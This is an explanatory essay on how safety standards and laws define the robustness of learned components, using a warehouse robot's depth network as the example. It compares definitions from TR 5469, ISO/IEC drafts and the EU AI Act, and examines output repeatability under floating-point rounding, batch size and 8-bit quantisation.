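# Robustness of learned systems as repeatable outputs across the input space, including reasonably foreseeable misuse

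## What a learned component is and what safety engineering asks of it

Engineers require robustness of components whose failure could injure people. In the strict sense, a robust component gives repeatable and predetermined outputs for every input in its input space, including inputs that arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. An emergency-stop button comes close to meeting this requirement because it has only two positions, in and out, and an engineer can test both. A neural network that turns camera images into distances has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and no engineer wrote the rule that links its inputs to its outputs. Whether the strict requirement makes sense for such a network, and what evidence could show that the network meets it, depends on what each part of the requirement means.

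### Programmed functions and fitted functions

A laser scanner on a vehicle might have to trigger a stop whenever an object comes closer than 1.5 metres. The programmer writes that requirement as a comparison between two numbers, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the line of code and back. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 (TR 5469), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, contrasts machine learning with this kind of software. In conventional software, the engineer's intention is expressed in the code in a logical order, so a person can follow the code to find out how and why it produced a decision. This is much harder with complex learned models.

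A learned component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. In the usual form, supervised learning, the developers collect $n$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with the output $y_i$ that they want for it. They choose a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, and run an algorithm that searches for parameters with a low loss:

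$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the function's output is from the desired output. For a network that estimates distances, $x_i$ could be a camera image, $y_i$ the measured distance at each pixel, and $\ell$ the average error in metres. A deep network, one with many layers of such computation, can have millions or billions of parameters. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the search rarely reaches zero loss. Even zero loss on the training examples would guarantee nothing about the loss on images the network receives after deployment. Statistical bounds on that later loss exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

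The engineers therefore still make decisions, but about data. The National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples that is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training inputs should get an output between their labels. According to TR 5469, where the selection of training data replaces a formal specification, there are no individual statements of required behaviour to trace when checking the component.

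Engineers also cannot easily address a learned component's risks one at a time. In conventional safety software, each identified risk has its own countermeasures, which engineers usually design so that they do not interfere with each other and can be tested separately. But if a developer of the distance network adds images of crouching workers because the network misjudges them, training on the enlarged set can change parameters throughout the network, which can also change its behaviour towards people on ladders.

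A learned component can still have a traceable requirement on its output, but it lacks the second half of the trace, from the requirement to the part of the component that fulfils it. An annex of TR 5469 gives "detect all pedestrians" as a goal that is hard to specify, because someone would have to define every case, including a person in a wheelchair. The same annex points to existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which break the task down into a requirement that a certain number of pixels or measurement samples return a value within a stated tolerance. That requirement applies whatever technology produces the value.

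### The vocabulary of functional safety

Most of the terms come from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context and at the current state of the art. The National Academies note, for example, that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial and in military service. Safety means freedom from risk above the tolerable level, so a machine that occasionally hurts someone can still count as safe.

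A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. In a warehouse with driverless trucks, a moving truck is a hazard, a collision with a worker is a hazardous event, and an automatic stop is a safety function.

Safety functions can fail in two ways. Random hardware failures happen when, for example, a chip wears out. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation removes them. TR 5469 recounts that attention moved from random hardware failures towards systematic ones as software took over safety functions. An error that a network acquired from a gap in its training data fits the definition of a systematic failure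 well. An identical spare unit would make the same error, and removing it requires changing the data or the design and training again.

The National Academies list the basic steps of a functional safety assessment as hazard analysis, risk assessment, development of mitigations, specification of safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance, and certification with its documentation. The order matters because acceptable behaviour is written down before design and testing begin, so a tester who finds a surprising output cannot decide afterwards that it was fine. A set of training examples fits awkwardly into this sequence because it serves as a specification and is also used to produce the design.

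Safety engineers also set numerical requirements, and they rate safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 for the least critical to 4 for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition in photographs, but the failure rates that safety standards allow in critical subsystems are below one in a billion, according to the National Academies. The comparison is loose because benchmark errors are measured per image and failure rates usually per hour of operation, but a more careful comparison would hardly close a gap of that size.

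### The warehouse robot

Annex B of TR 5469 gives a small example of an autonomous platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. Its software has two domains. The application domain receives tasks by radio from a fleet management system and handles localisation, navigation and mapping. The safety domain contains the emergency stop, protective stop, speed limitation and muting (the temporary automatic suspension of a safety function). The example assumes that the safety functions are independent of one another and that the application domain cannot interfere with the safety domain.

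Only the protective stop uses machine learning. It works in five steps:

1. Cameras around the robot take images.
2. A neural network, the depth network, turns an image into a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance.
3. Conventional software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view of the scene.
4. A further piece of software checks that view for a safety violation.
5. If there is one, the system sends a protective stop to the motor.

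The learned part is the depth network in step 2, which produces the depth image directly. TR 5469 excludes everything else from the example, on the grounds that existing standards are enough to validate it. It also assumes that each sensor performs the safety function independently, so the example does not count a second camera as a check on the first.

Although the network performs only one of the five steps, the check in step 4 relies entirely on its depth image for information about the warehouse. Suppose the check uses the same rule as the laser scanner, stopping the robot for anything nearer than 1.5 metres, and a worker stands 1.2 metres away. If the network estimates the distance as 1.6 metres, the check finds no violation and the robot drives on, even though all the conventional code meets its requirements. An error of the same size on a shelf ten metres away has no effect. If the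 network instead places a worker who is 1.9 metres away within the 1.5 metre limit, the robot stops unnecessarily. The safety of the stop therefore depends as much on where the network errs as on how often.

### The definition and its parts

The definition of robustness given at the outset does not appear in that wording in TR 5469, though the ideas behind it do. It is easier to examine in symbols. Let $X$ be the input space, the set of inputs over which someone makes a claim about the component. Let $f_r(x)$ be the output for input $x$ on run $r$, and let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable outputs for $x$, settled before the test or the deployment. The component is robust if, for every $x$ in $X$ and any two runs $r$ and $s$ under the stated conditions,

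1. $f_r(x)$ and $f_s(x)$ are the same, or differ by no more than a stated tolerance (repeatable output);
2. $f_r(x)$ and $f_s(x)$ both lie in $A(x)$ (predetermined output);

and if $X$ contains the inputs that reasonably foreseeable misuse brings about as well as those of intended use.

The two numbered conditions are independent. A depth network that puts the worker at 1.6 metres instead of 1.2 on every run satisfies the first but not the second. If the specification accepts 1.1 to 1.3 metres but allows a difference of only one centimetre between runs, a network whose output varies between 1.15 and 1.25 metres satisfies the second but not the first.

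The conditions don't mention coverage, the share of a defined set that data, tests or proofs have reached. But they apply to every input, so a claim of robustness needs evidence about every input, and coverage measures how far that evidence goes. The choice of $X$ determines whether the definition includes misuse, whose exact meaning needs separate discussion. It also largely determines how demanding the definition is, since a developer who draws $X$ narrowly enough can make almost any component count as robust. The definition also requires a choice of output, which can be the depth image, where the learned part ends, or the stop signal, which is what matters to the worker. The depth image can vary slightly from run to run while the stop signal stays the same.

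Each part has a recognisable root:

- The word "repeatable" has a counterpart in the introduction to TR 5469, which contrasts models that go on learning in service with "rigorously tested, ideally deterministic and repeatable behaviour". The concern there is that verification loses its value once the tested function changes.
- The reach over all inputs has a parallel in the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body. It describes traditional safety arguments as resting on proof that a system operates deterministically and that its operation is safe "across all functionality".
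- Predetermined output corresponds to the idea of a test oracle, the source of information that decides whether a test passed. For the depth network, TR 5469 lists two things to settle before anyone can assess performance: what counts as a correct output for a given input, and what range of inputs the assessment covers.
- Misuse comes from risk assessment. Under IEC 61508 this extends to intended use and to reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, from an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise speaks of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse".

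Other bodies define robustness differently. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds that the European Union's AI Act leaves the term underspecified.

The definition is stricter than functional safety, under which some residual risk is acceptable and a rare failure with mild consequences may be tolerable. The definition must hold for every input in $X$. A depth network that gets one image in ten million wrong is therefore not robust in this sense, even if the risk analysis shows that the truck is acceptably safe.

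### Three classes of technology

TR 5469 is a guide with no binding requirements. It is meant to make developers of safety-related systems aware of the properties and risk factors of AI technologies and the safety methods available for them. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. A guide was needed because the established functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some of them forbade it. A follow-up document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to turn the guidance into preliminary requirements. The Institution of Engineering and Technology said publication was planned for 2026.

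TR 5469 centers on a classification of technologies by how well existing safety methods cover them. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements, methods and techniques that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Neither approach works for Class III. A second scale, the usage level, records how much the technology matters to safety, from A1, where it sits in a safety-relevant system and automated decisions are possible, to D, where strict separation keeps it from affecting any safety function. At level D, the existing approach to risk applies to every class. At all other levels, no adequate set of methods for Class III technology was known when the document appeared in 2024.

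A model's class depends largely on where its parameters came from. If engineers set them by hand, as they can for a simple linear function, the parameters express engineering knowledge that others can review, and the model can go into Class I. A model whose parameters an algorithm derived from data can also be in Class I if people can analyse and verify those parameters. Neural networks often fail this condition because they need not represent a task in a way that resembles human reasoning, which leaves their parameters too complex for anyone to understand and verify. TR 5469 therefore regards deep learning models as more likely to belong to Class II or Class III. The class applies to each element rather than to the whole product. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic, for example, belong to Class I because they are ordinary software that engineers can review as usual.

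The warehouse robot's depth network has usage level A1, since its output feeds an automatic decision to stop, and TR 5469 places it in Class II. The reasoning starts from three stages of making and running a model: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and producing outputs. For each stage, the developers name desirable properties, break them down into topics, find methods that address the topics, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. The properties desired for the robot include specifiability, verifiability and robustness, which here has the narrower meaning of tolerance to input disturbed by causes such as hardware faults, environmental factors and ageing. If methods exist for all the properties, the technology is Class II.

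That is a fairly weak result for a component on which a worker's safety depends. The annex works through only one property, verifiability, at the output stage, and says the same analysis applies to the others. Even for verifiability, the criteria list kinds of measurement (per pixel, per image, per sequence, per data set) and kinds of document, such as test plans and independently reviewed results, but set no threshold that a network would have to reach. The rating therefore shows that a developer has methods for arguing that a depth network is safe, but leaves open whether any particular network would pass.

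## How standards and laws define robustness

Standards and laws define robustness in several ways, so whether a particular depth network would pass an assessment depends on the definition its assessors use. Almost all the definitions require something to stay the same while conditions change. In some, the output for each image must stay the same, and in others, an average score over many images. European law does not specify a measure and focuses mainly on preventing harm.

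### Maintained performance

The broadest definition comes from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations behind TR 5469. The draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029, their series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Performance here means a numerical measure of how well, not how fast, the system turns inputs into outputs, such as the share of correct stop decisions. ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, has almost the same definition but uses "functional correctness" instead of "performance", according to arc42, a reference site for software architects.

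The draft requires developers to document the domain in which the system should work and the perturbations, or disturbances of the input, that it should withstand. For the depth network, these might include dim light, dust on the lens and electronic noise in the camera. The draft does not require testing under every circumstance, which would be impossible. Developers can also assess behaviour outside the intended domain, which the draft treats as a separate kind of robustness.

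The draft describes two main kinds of measurement. In one, testers compute an average score $S$ on ordinary data and again on disturbed data, and take the difference:

$$\text{performance drop} = S(D_{\text{ordinary}}) - S(D_{\text{disturbed}})$$

In the other, they check the response to a disturbance case by case. They might darken 1,000 recorded images, compare the network's outputs before and after, and report the percentage of images on which it responded wrongly. To do this, they must define a wrong response. A stability requirement allows no change in the output, while a sensitivity requirement allows change within a limit. For example, darkening an image should not change the stop decision, but a developer might let it change each distance by up to two centimetres.

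With either measurement, the network counts as robust if the result is below a threshold the developers set beforehand. This resembles the "predetermined" part of the strict definition, but the threshold applies to a statistic, so it allows some wrong outputs. Developers also do not have to set the threshold at the start of a project. If they do not, they set it during development based on the network's baseline performance, when they already know roughly what the network can achieve.

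The wording could still change. ISO/IEC list the document as under development, and StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, an entry in a European standards database, lists it as a draft. ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, gives 28 April 2026 as the date voting on the draft closes. In the already published second part of the series, ISO/IEC (2023) also describe robustness as maintained performance. They add that statistics can demonstrate robustness, but that proving it takes some form of formal (mathematical) analysis.

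In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines robustness slightly more narrowly, as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions. For the model itself, EASA separates stability from robustness in adverse conditions.

### Tolerance to variation in the input

Redman, Ward and Carrico wrote *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) for an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute project that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US aviation regulator. They define robustness as "the tolerance of system outputs to variations in the inputs" over the foreseeable operating conditions. The variation can come from sensor noise, a failing sensor, an unfamiliar operating condition or an attacker. Redman and colleagues consider the source largely irrelevant, because a system that reacts strongly to small changes is unsafe whatever causes them.

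Tolerance means different things for the warehouse robot's two outputs. Depth is continuous, so a tolerant depth network's distances change only slightly when the image changes slightly. The stop decision has only two values, so tolerance means that small changes to an image do not change the decision.

A depth network can, in principle, meet this requirement everywhere in its input space, but a stop decision cannot. At the boundary between "drive" and "stop", such as when a worker stands almost exactly 1.5 metres away, an arbitrarily small change in the image switches the decision. Redman and colleagues point out that the only classifier that is robust for every input gives the same output for every input, which makes it useless as a classifier. A depth network with unlimited tolerance would be just as useless, because it would output the same distances for an empty aisle as for an aisle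 with a worker in it. Engineers therefore have to use their knowledge of the application to decide how much the output should respond to changes in the input.

### Invalid inputs and stressful conditions

Software engineers used the term "robustness" long before they applied it to neural networks. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, defined it in its 1990 glossary as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. For example, a robust payroll program rejects a date whose month is 13 instead of crashing.

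For the warehouse robot, half an image from the camera is an invalid input, and an overheating processor is a stressful condition. Conventional code can detect both and stop the motor. Dust on the lens is harder to classify because the image is misleading but still formally valid, with the right size and format. The older definition therefore suits the software around a learned component better than the component itself.

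### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those from interaction with people or other systems. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A separate paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. ISO/IEC, by contrast, count resistance to deliberately misleading inputs as part of robustness.

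"Appropriate" and "as possible" set no measurable level, which is part of the vagueness Tamponi and colleagues criticised. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, makes the purpose clearer. It concerns preventing or minimising harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour, and it mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt operation when a system leaves predetermined boundaries. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, quotes the recital in a guide for companies and concludes that if nobody can adequately guarantee a system's robustness, the system must be able to stop in a controlled way. A sudden change of output, such as a protective stop, can thus be a robust response under the Act.

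AESIA also suggests how a provider might test the robustness of software that detects false reports. The provider changes 5 percent of the words in each report at random and checks whether the classification stays the same. AESIA describes stability as a controlled degree of change in the output, whereas the ISO/IEC draft defines it as no change, so two assessors who both test "stability" could apply different criteria. A harmonised European standard, prEN 18229-2, is supposed to settle how to assess accuracy and robustness, but it was still in development in December 2025. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

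| Definition | What stays fixed | What varies | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | An acceptable output for every input | Inputs within $X$, and repeated runs | Each output |
| ISO/IEC draft | Level of performance | Listed disturbances and domains | An average score, or the share of failed cases |
| Redman and colleagues | The output, within a tolerance | Inputs, over foreseeable conditions | Change in the output |
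| Older software sense | Correct functioning | Invalid inputs and stressful conditions | Each response |
| Article 15 | Consistent performance | Time, errors, faults and attacks | Left open, though the aim is to limit harm |

### Three robots

Three hypothetical robots show how much these definitions differ. Each follows a rule to stop for anything nearer than 1.5 metres. Each is shown the same 1,000 warehouse scenes twice, once in bright light and once in dim light, and 100 of the scenes contain something closer than that.

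- The always-stop robot sends a stop signal whatever its cameras record.
- The shifting-error robot makes the wrong decision in 20 scenes in bright light and in 20 different scenes in dim light.
- The constant-error robot overestimates every distance by a third in any light, so a worker 1.2 metres away appears at 1.6 metres.

| Definition | Always-stop robot | Shifting-error robot | Constant-error robot |
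|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition, for the stop signal | Depends on the specification | Not robust | Not robust |
| ISO/IEC draft, performance drop | Robust | Robust | Robust |
| ISO/IEC draft, case by case | Robust | Not robust if the threshold is below 4 percent | Robust |
| Redman and colleagues | Robust | Not robust | Robust |
| Older software sense | Depends on the specification | Not robust | Not robust |
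| Article 15 | Consistent but inaccurate | Probably acceptable | Consistent but inaccurate |

The performance drop is zero for all three. The always-stop robot is right in the 100 scenes with a nearby object and wrong in the other 900, so its accuracy is 10 percent in either light. The shifting-error robot scores 98 percent both times. A case-by-case comparison shows that dim light changed its decision in 40 scenes, making 20 wrong and 20 right. These changes cancel out in the average, but that does not help a worker in one of the scenes that became wrong.

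The constant-error robot also passes the case-by-case test, since dim light changes none of its outputs, yet it stops only for objects within 1.125 metres. ISO/IEC treat robustness as an addition to performance that developers measure separately. Any sensible performance requirement would exclude this robot, but a robustness result alone would not reveal the problem. Redman and colleagues are even more lenient in a note that describes a machine learning system as having failed if a systemic error makes its outputs non-repeatable, since this robot's outputs are perfectly repeatable.

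The always-stop robot can fail the performance test even though its output never changes. ISO/IEC treat a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness concern, and give the example of a speech recogniser developed for equal numbers of men and women but then used mostly by men. If the always-stop robot moves to a quieter warehouse, where only 50 scenes in 1,000 contain a nearby object, its accuracy falls from 10 to 5 percent.

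Under the strict definition, whether this robot is robust depends on $A(x)$, the set of acceptable outputs. If the specification only requires a stop when something is near, stopping is always acceptable and the robot is perfectly robust. If it also requires the robot to drive when the aisle is clear, the robot is not robust. A specification written purely for safety could easily omit the requirement to drive, because an unnecessary stop rarely hurts anyone. But if the robot never delivers anything, staff will look for a way to disable the stop.

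### Accuracy, reliability and resilience

Accuracy is how close a system's outputs are to the correct ones, usually on typical data. AESIA treats robustness as a separate property, one aim of which is to preserve the accuracy that a system reached in training and testing. The strict definition combines the two, because it requires outputs to be within $A(x)$. The constant-error robot therefore doesn't meet the strict definition, though it meets several of the other definitions.

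Reliability concerns how consistently a system delivers correct service over time. ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as one component of reliability, but the first part of the 24029 series (ISO/IEC, 2021) lists the two side by side, along with accuracy and resiliency. In practice, a system can be reliable without being robust. For example, a depth network that fails only on workers in reflective vests could run for years without an error in a warehouse where nobody wears one.

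Resilience usually means recovery from a disturbance. A robot that stops when its camera loses signal and resumes work when the signal returns is resilient, even though its depth images were useless in between. Article 15 blurs the distinction between resilience and robustness by describing robustness as resilience to errors and faults.

### The case for and against the strict definition

The strict definition is easy to audit. Given a set of images and the acceptable outputs for each, an auditor can run the network again and check every result. An average depends more on who chose the data. If someone added 9,000 easy images of empty aisles to the bright-light test, and the shifting-error robot got them all right, its accuracy would rise from 98 to 99.8 percent even though nobody had corrected any errors. Like any test, the audit covers only the images on the list, but under the strict definition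 the developer at least cannot present a high score as proof that the network is robust on the remaining inputs.

A more practical objection is that someone has to specify which outputs are acceptable. Redman and colleagues describe the lack of detailed specifications, and therefore of a test oracle, as an open research problem. A stability test avoids much of this work because testers only compare the outputs before and after a disturbance, without measuring the true distances. This helps in a warehouse with thousands of possible scenes, but the robot with the constant error would pass the test.

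The strict definition also fits how engineers specify safety functions. A protective stop is meant to prevent a particular hazardous event, and 900 correct decisions in empty aisles do not make up for one collision. Redman and colleagues note that embedded software in safety-critical areas has traditionally had to be almost completely predictable under all conditions.

The main argument against this definition is that no realistic perception network could satisfy it. TR 5469 describes even robustness in the usual, narrower sense as currently difficult for machine learning. For demanding applications it calls for some numerical or formal analysis of stability, which is still far from a guarantee for every input. Redman and colleagues quote the view that developers must assume a learned component will fail periodically.

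Defenders of the strict definition can respond by applying it to the whole system. Redman and colleagues examined designs in which a monitor intervenes when a learned component's behaviour goes out of bounds, and concluded that they could maintain adequate safety if the monitor detects and intercepts the problem quickly enough. The stop signal might then meet the strict definition even though the depth image does not. But this works only if the monitor can recognise a wrong depth image. A laser scanner that could do so for every worker in the robot's path could probably trigger the stop by itself, and the safety case would no longer depend on the network.

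The strict definition also does not account for severity. Engineers can partly address this through $A(x)$. They might accept an error of a metre at long range, where it does not affect the stop, but accept only small underestimates and no overestimates near the stopping limit. Two networks that each break the specification once still get the same result, even if one misjudges a cardboard box and the other a person. The strict definition is therefore more useful for writing requirements than for deciding whether a robot may enter service, which also depends on how often the robot breaks the requirements and who gets hurt when it does.

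## What makes an output repeatable

A depth network can usually produce repeatable output, as the strict definition requires, if the stated conditions are limited to one computer and one software version. This is much harder if the conditions also cover every robot in a fleet and next year's software.

### Four demands

Engineers can mean four different things by a repeatable output:

| Demand | Runs compared | What must match |
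|---|---|---|
| Same bits | Two runs on one machine | Every digit of the output |
| Same decision | Runs on different machines | The choice to stop or drive |
| Same distribution | Many runs of a component that makes random choices | How often each output occurs |
| Same behaviour after an update | The old version and the new one | At least the outputs that were acceptable before |

A safety claim about the protective stop requires every robot it covers to make the same decision given the same input, because engineers test a few robots and rely on the rest to decide as those did. The claim doesn't require bit-identical outputs, since a disagreement in the tenth decimal place of a distance makes no difference to a worker. Bit-identical outputs are still useful because an investigator can replay a recorded image after an accident and see exactly what the robot computed.

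A safety stop needs more than a steady distribution of outputs. A component that stops for a nearby worker in 99 runs out of 100 has a steady distribution, but it hits someone in the remaining run. The safety claim does not apply to an updated version until someone shows that this version also decides acceptably. The requirement should not be identical behaviour, because developers usually update a network to change some of its outputs.

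A component can produce bit-identical output every time it runs on one machine and still make a different decision on another. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compared language models that choose a drone's next action on a Mac and on a small computer board. For each model, the researchers reran 20 questions on which the two computers had disagreed, three times on each computer. All 20 disagreements reappeared every time, and each computer reproduced its own scores exactly. The computers still disagreed when given the same encoded input, which ruled out a difference in how they prepared the question as the cause.

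### Rounding and the order of addition

Most of this variation starts with rounding. Double precision, a common 64-bit number format, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. It cannot hold 0.1 exactly, so the computer stores the nearest number it can represent, and it rounds again after every addition. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 \;\rightarrow\; 0.30000000000000004 + 0.3 \;\rightarrow\; 0.6000000000000001$$

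$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) \;\rightarrow\; 0.1 + 0.5 \;\rightarrow\; 0.6$$

Suppose the depth network's last step for one pixel is to add three contributions, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and divide the sum by 0.4 to convert it to metres. Exact arithmetic gives 1.5 metres. In double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 1.5000000000000002 metres, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 1.4999999999999998. These estimates differ by less than the width of a proton, but the robot stops for anything nearer than 1.5 metres, so it drives on in the first case and stops in the second.

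Real estimates rarely fall so close to the threshold. If two runs' estimates never differ by more than $\delta$, the decisions can differ only when both estimates lie within $\delta$ of the threshold. If estimates from two machines may differ by up to two centimetres, engineers can set the stopping distance at 1.52 metres. Then, whenever the tested machine would have estimated less than 1.5 metres, any other machine estimates less than 1.52 and stops. Two robots may still treat a box at 1.51 metres differently, but either decision is acceptable.

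The hard part is knowing $\delta$. Networks usually calculate in single precision, with 32 bits and about seven digits, or in something coarser, and each intermediate value may be the sum of thousands of products. Later layers can then enlarge or shrink the discrepancy. (The same rounding errors can undermine formal proofs that assume exact arithmetic.)

### Parallel sums and batch size

A graphics processor (GPU) speeds up a long sum by dividing it among parallel threads and then combining their partial results. If the program combines them in whatever order the threads finish, the rounding can change from run to run. Other operations can also depend on which thread finishes first. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested an operation that places values into a larger grid. They ran it 10,000 times with identical inputs, in which several values were bound for the same position.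 An NVIDIA processor gave the same output every time, while an AMD processor gave three different outputs.

Such races were long the standard explanation for why language models give varying answers to the same prompt. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly they choose it. At temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by sending a large model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Each token depends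 on the text before it, so a tiny numerical change that alters one token can change the rest of the answer.

Horace He and colleagues found that most individual operations in the model repeated exactly, which would not have happened if the results depended on which thread finished first. The outputs varied because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the processor splits up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. A user who sends the same prompt twice cannot control how many other people are using the server. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an observation from Horace He's study that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

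The remedy is to write each operation so that it adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 completions were identical. The first version made generation 61.5 percent slower, and LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of 34.35 percent in SGLang, its software for running language models.

A network that processes each input in one pass, such as a depth network, has no chain of tokens in which a small change could grow, and the effects are milder. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers, which sort texts into categories in one or a few passes. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced every bit. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered the scores slightly but never the chosen category. In bf16, a 16-bit format, the same change moved up to 56.7 percentage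 points of probability between categories, and the chosen category changed mostly where the top two had been nearly tied.

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) likewise found no changed prediction in 10,000 trials that compared single with batched multiplication. The trials used random matrices, though, and 10,000 trials without a change show only that the rate of changes is probably below about 0.03 percent. A safety function may need a failure rate thousands of times lower.

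The warehouse robot has no other users, but its batch size could still change. If it processes images from four cameras together and one camera fails, the batch shrinks to three. The network might then compute slightly different depths from the remaining images, when the robot already has less information than usual. Its designers could avoid this by replacing the missing image with a blank one, as long as the network processes each image separately.

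The largest effect that Kasa and colleagues measured came from padding, the filler tokens that make short texts as long as the longest in their batch. Changing the amount of padding changed about 10 percent of the predicted categories. In some models, the filler shifted the position number of every real word, so the network received a different input even though the text was the same. Numbering only the real words fixed this, which more precise arithmetic would not have done. A new version of the software that crops or resizes images could have a similar effect on a network that processes camera images.

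### New processors and compilers

Wen and colleagues built 100,000 artificial networks from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on processors from five manufacturers. For the 87,840 networks that ran on all five, they compared the outputs with those from NVIDIA's processor and ignored differences within a small tolerance. The outputs differed for 0.2 percent of networks on AMD's processor, 0.4 percent on Intel's, 5.1 percent on Huawei's and 14.1 percent on a Mac. A compiler translates a network into instructions for a particular processor, and it may merge or reorder calculations to save time. This optional step changed the results of roughly another 1.1 percent of networks on the Huawei and Mac machines.

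These percentages are weak evidence about any one depth network, because the test networks were artificial and their inputs random. Some of the causes would still matter for a robot. When a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero, the computer normally records NaN ("not a number"). Wen and colleagues found that a common operation on the Mac sometimes turned NaN into zero without warning. Under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, "NaN is less than 1.5" is false, so a simple check that stops the robot when the distance is below 1.5 would let it drive on. A zero would look like an object touching the camera, and the robot would stop. The same fault in the network could cause opposite decisions on two machines, unless the software checks for invalid values first.

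Established networks in 32-bit arithmetic are much more repeatable. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and changed only the arithmetic library. Some bits of the output changed for all 1,000 images, but the chosen category never did. On average, the outputs from the two libraries matched in the first 15 of the 23 bits that hold a number's fraction. For a depth of 1.5 metres, that would be a difference of about 0.03 millimetres.

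The largest comparison of decisions gave a similar result. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier for use with four common software packages, then compared every decision with the original's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed a decision. One package, however, used a faster and less precise format by default when users requested 32 bits. A team could therefore switch formats without knowing it, and in this comparison the switch changed nine decisions of one image classifier.

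### Eight-bit arithmetic

Small computers often run networks in 8-bit integers, which are faster to process on suitable chips and take a quarter of the memory. Converting a network to this format is called quantisation. For each group of values, the converter chooses a scale $s$ and replaces every value $x$ with a whole number:

$$q = \text{round}(x / s)$$

Eight bits can represent only 256 different whole numbers. If the depth network's final output had to cover 0 to 10 metres in 8 bits, each step would be about four centimetres. Designers can keep the final output in a finer format, but rounding inside the network still affects it. *MuyBridge* (2026), which estimates a person's centre of mass from phone video, compressed a depth network mostly to 8 bits and kept the most sensitive parts at 16. The average error rose by 0.8 to 2.3 percent of the true distance, depending on the test images.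 At 1.5 metres that is one to four centimetres, which a designer would have to include in the stopping distance.

Quantisation can change many of a classifier's decisions with little change in accuracy. In four of Rane's 8-bit conversions of image classifiers, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original, but between 2.42 and 4.07 percent of decisions changed. One conversion corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Other 8-bit conversions, of two networks designed for phones, lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 84 percentage points, which any accuracy test would reveal.

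In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) tested whether one 8-bit network with fixed scales makes the same decisions on different processors. Pairs of processors that used the same integer routine agreed on all 1,000 images. Pairs that used different routines agreed on only 958 to 965, although accuracy hardly changed. In 32-bit arithmetic, every pair that Shin measured agreed on all 1,000. Shin tested only one device of each type, so the exact figures may not hold for other devices.

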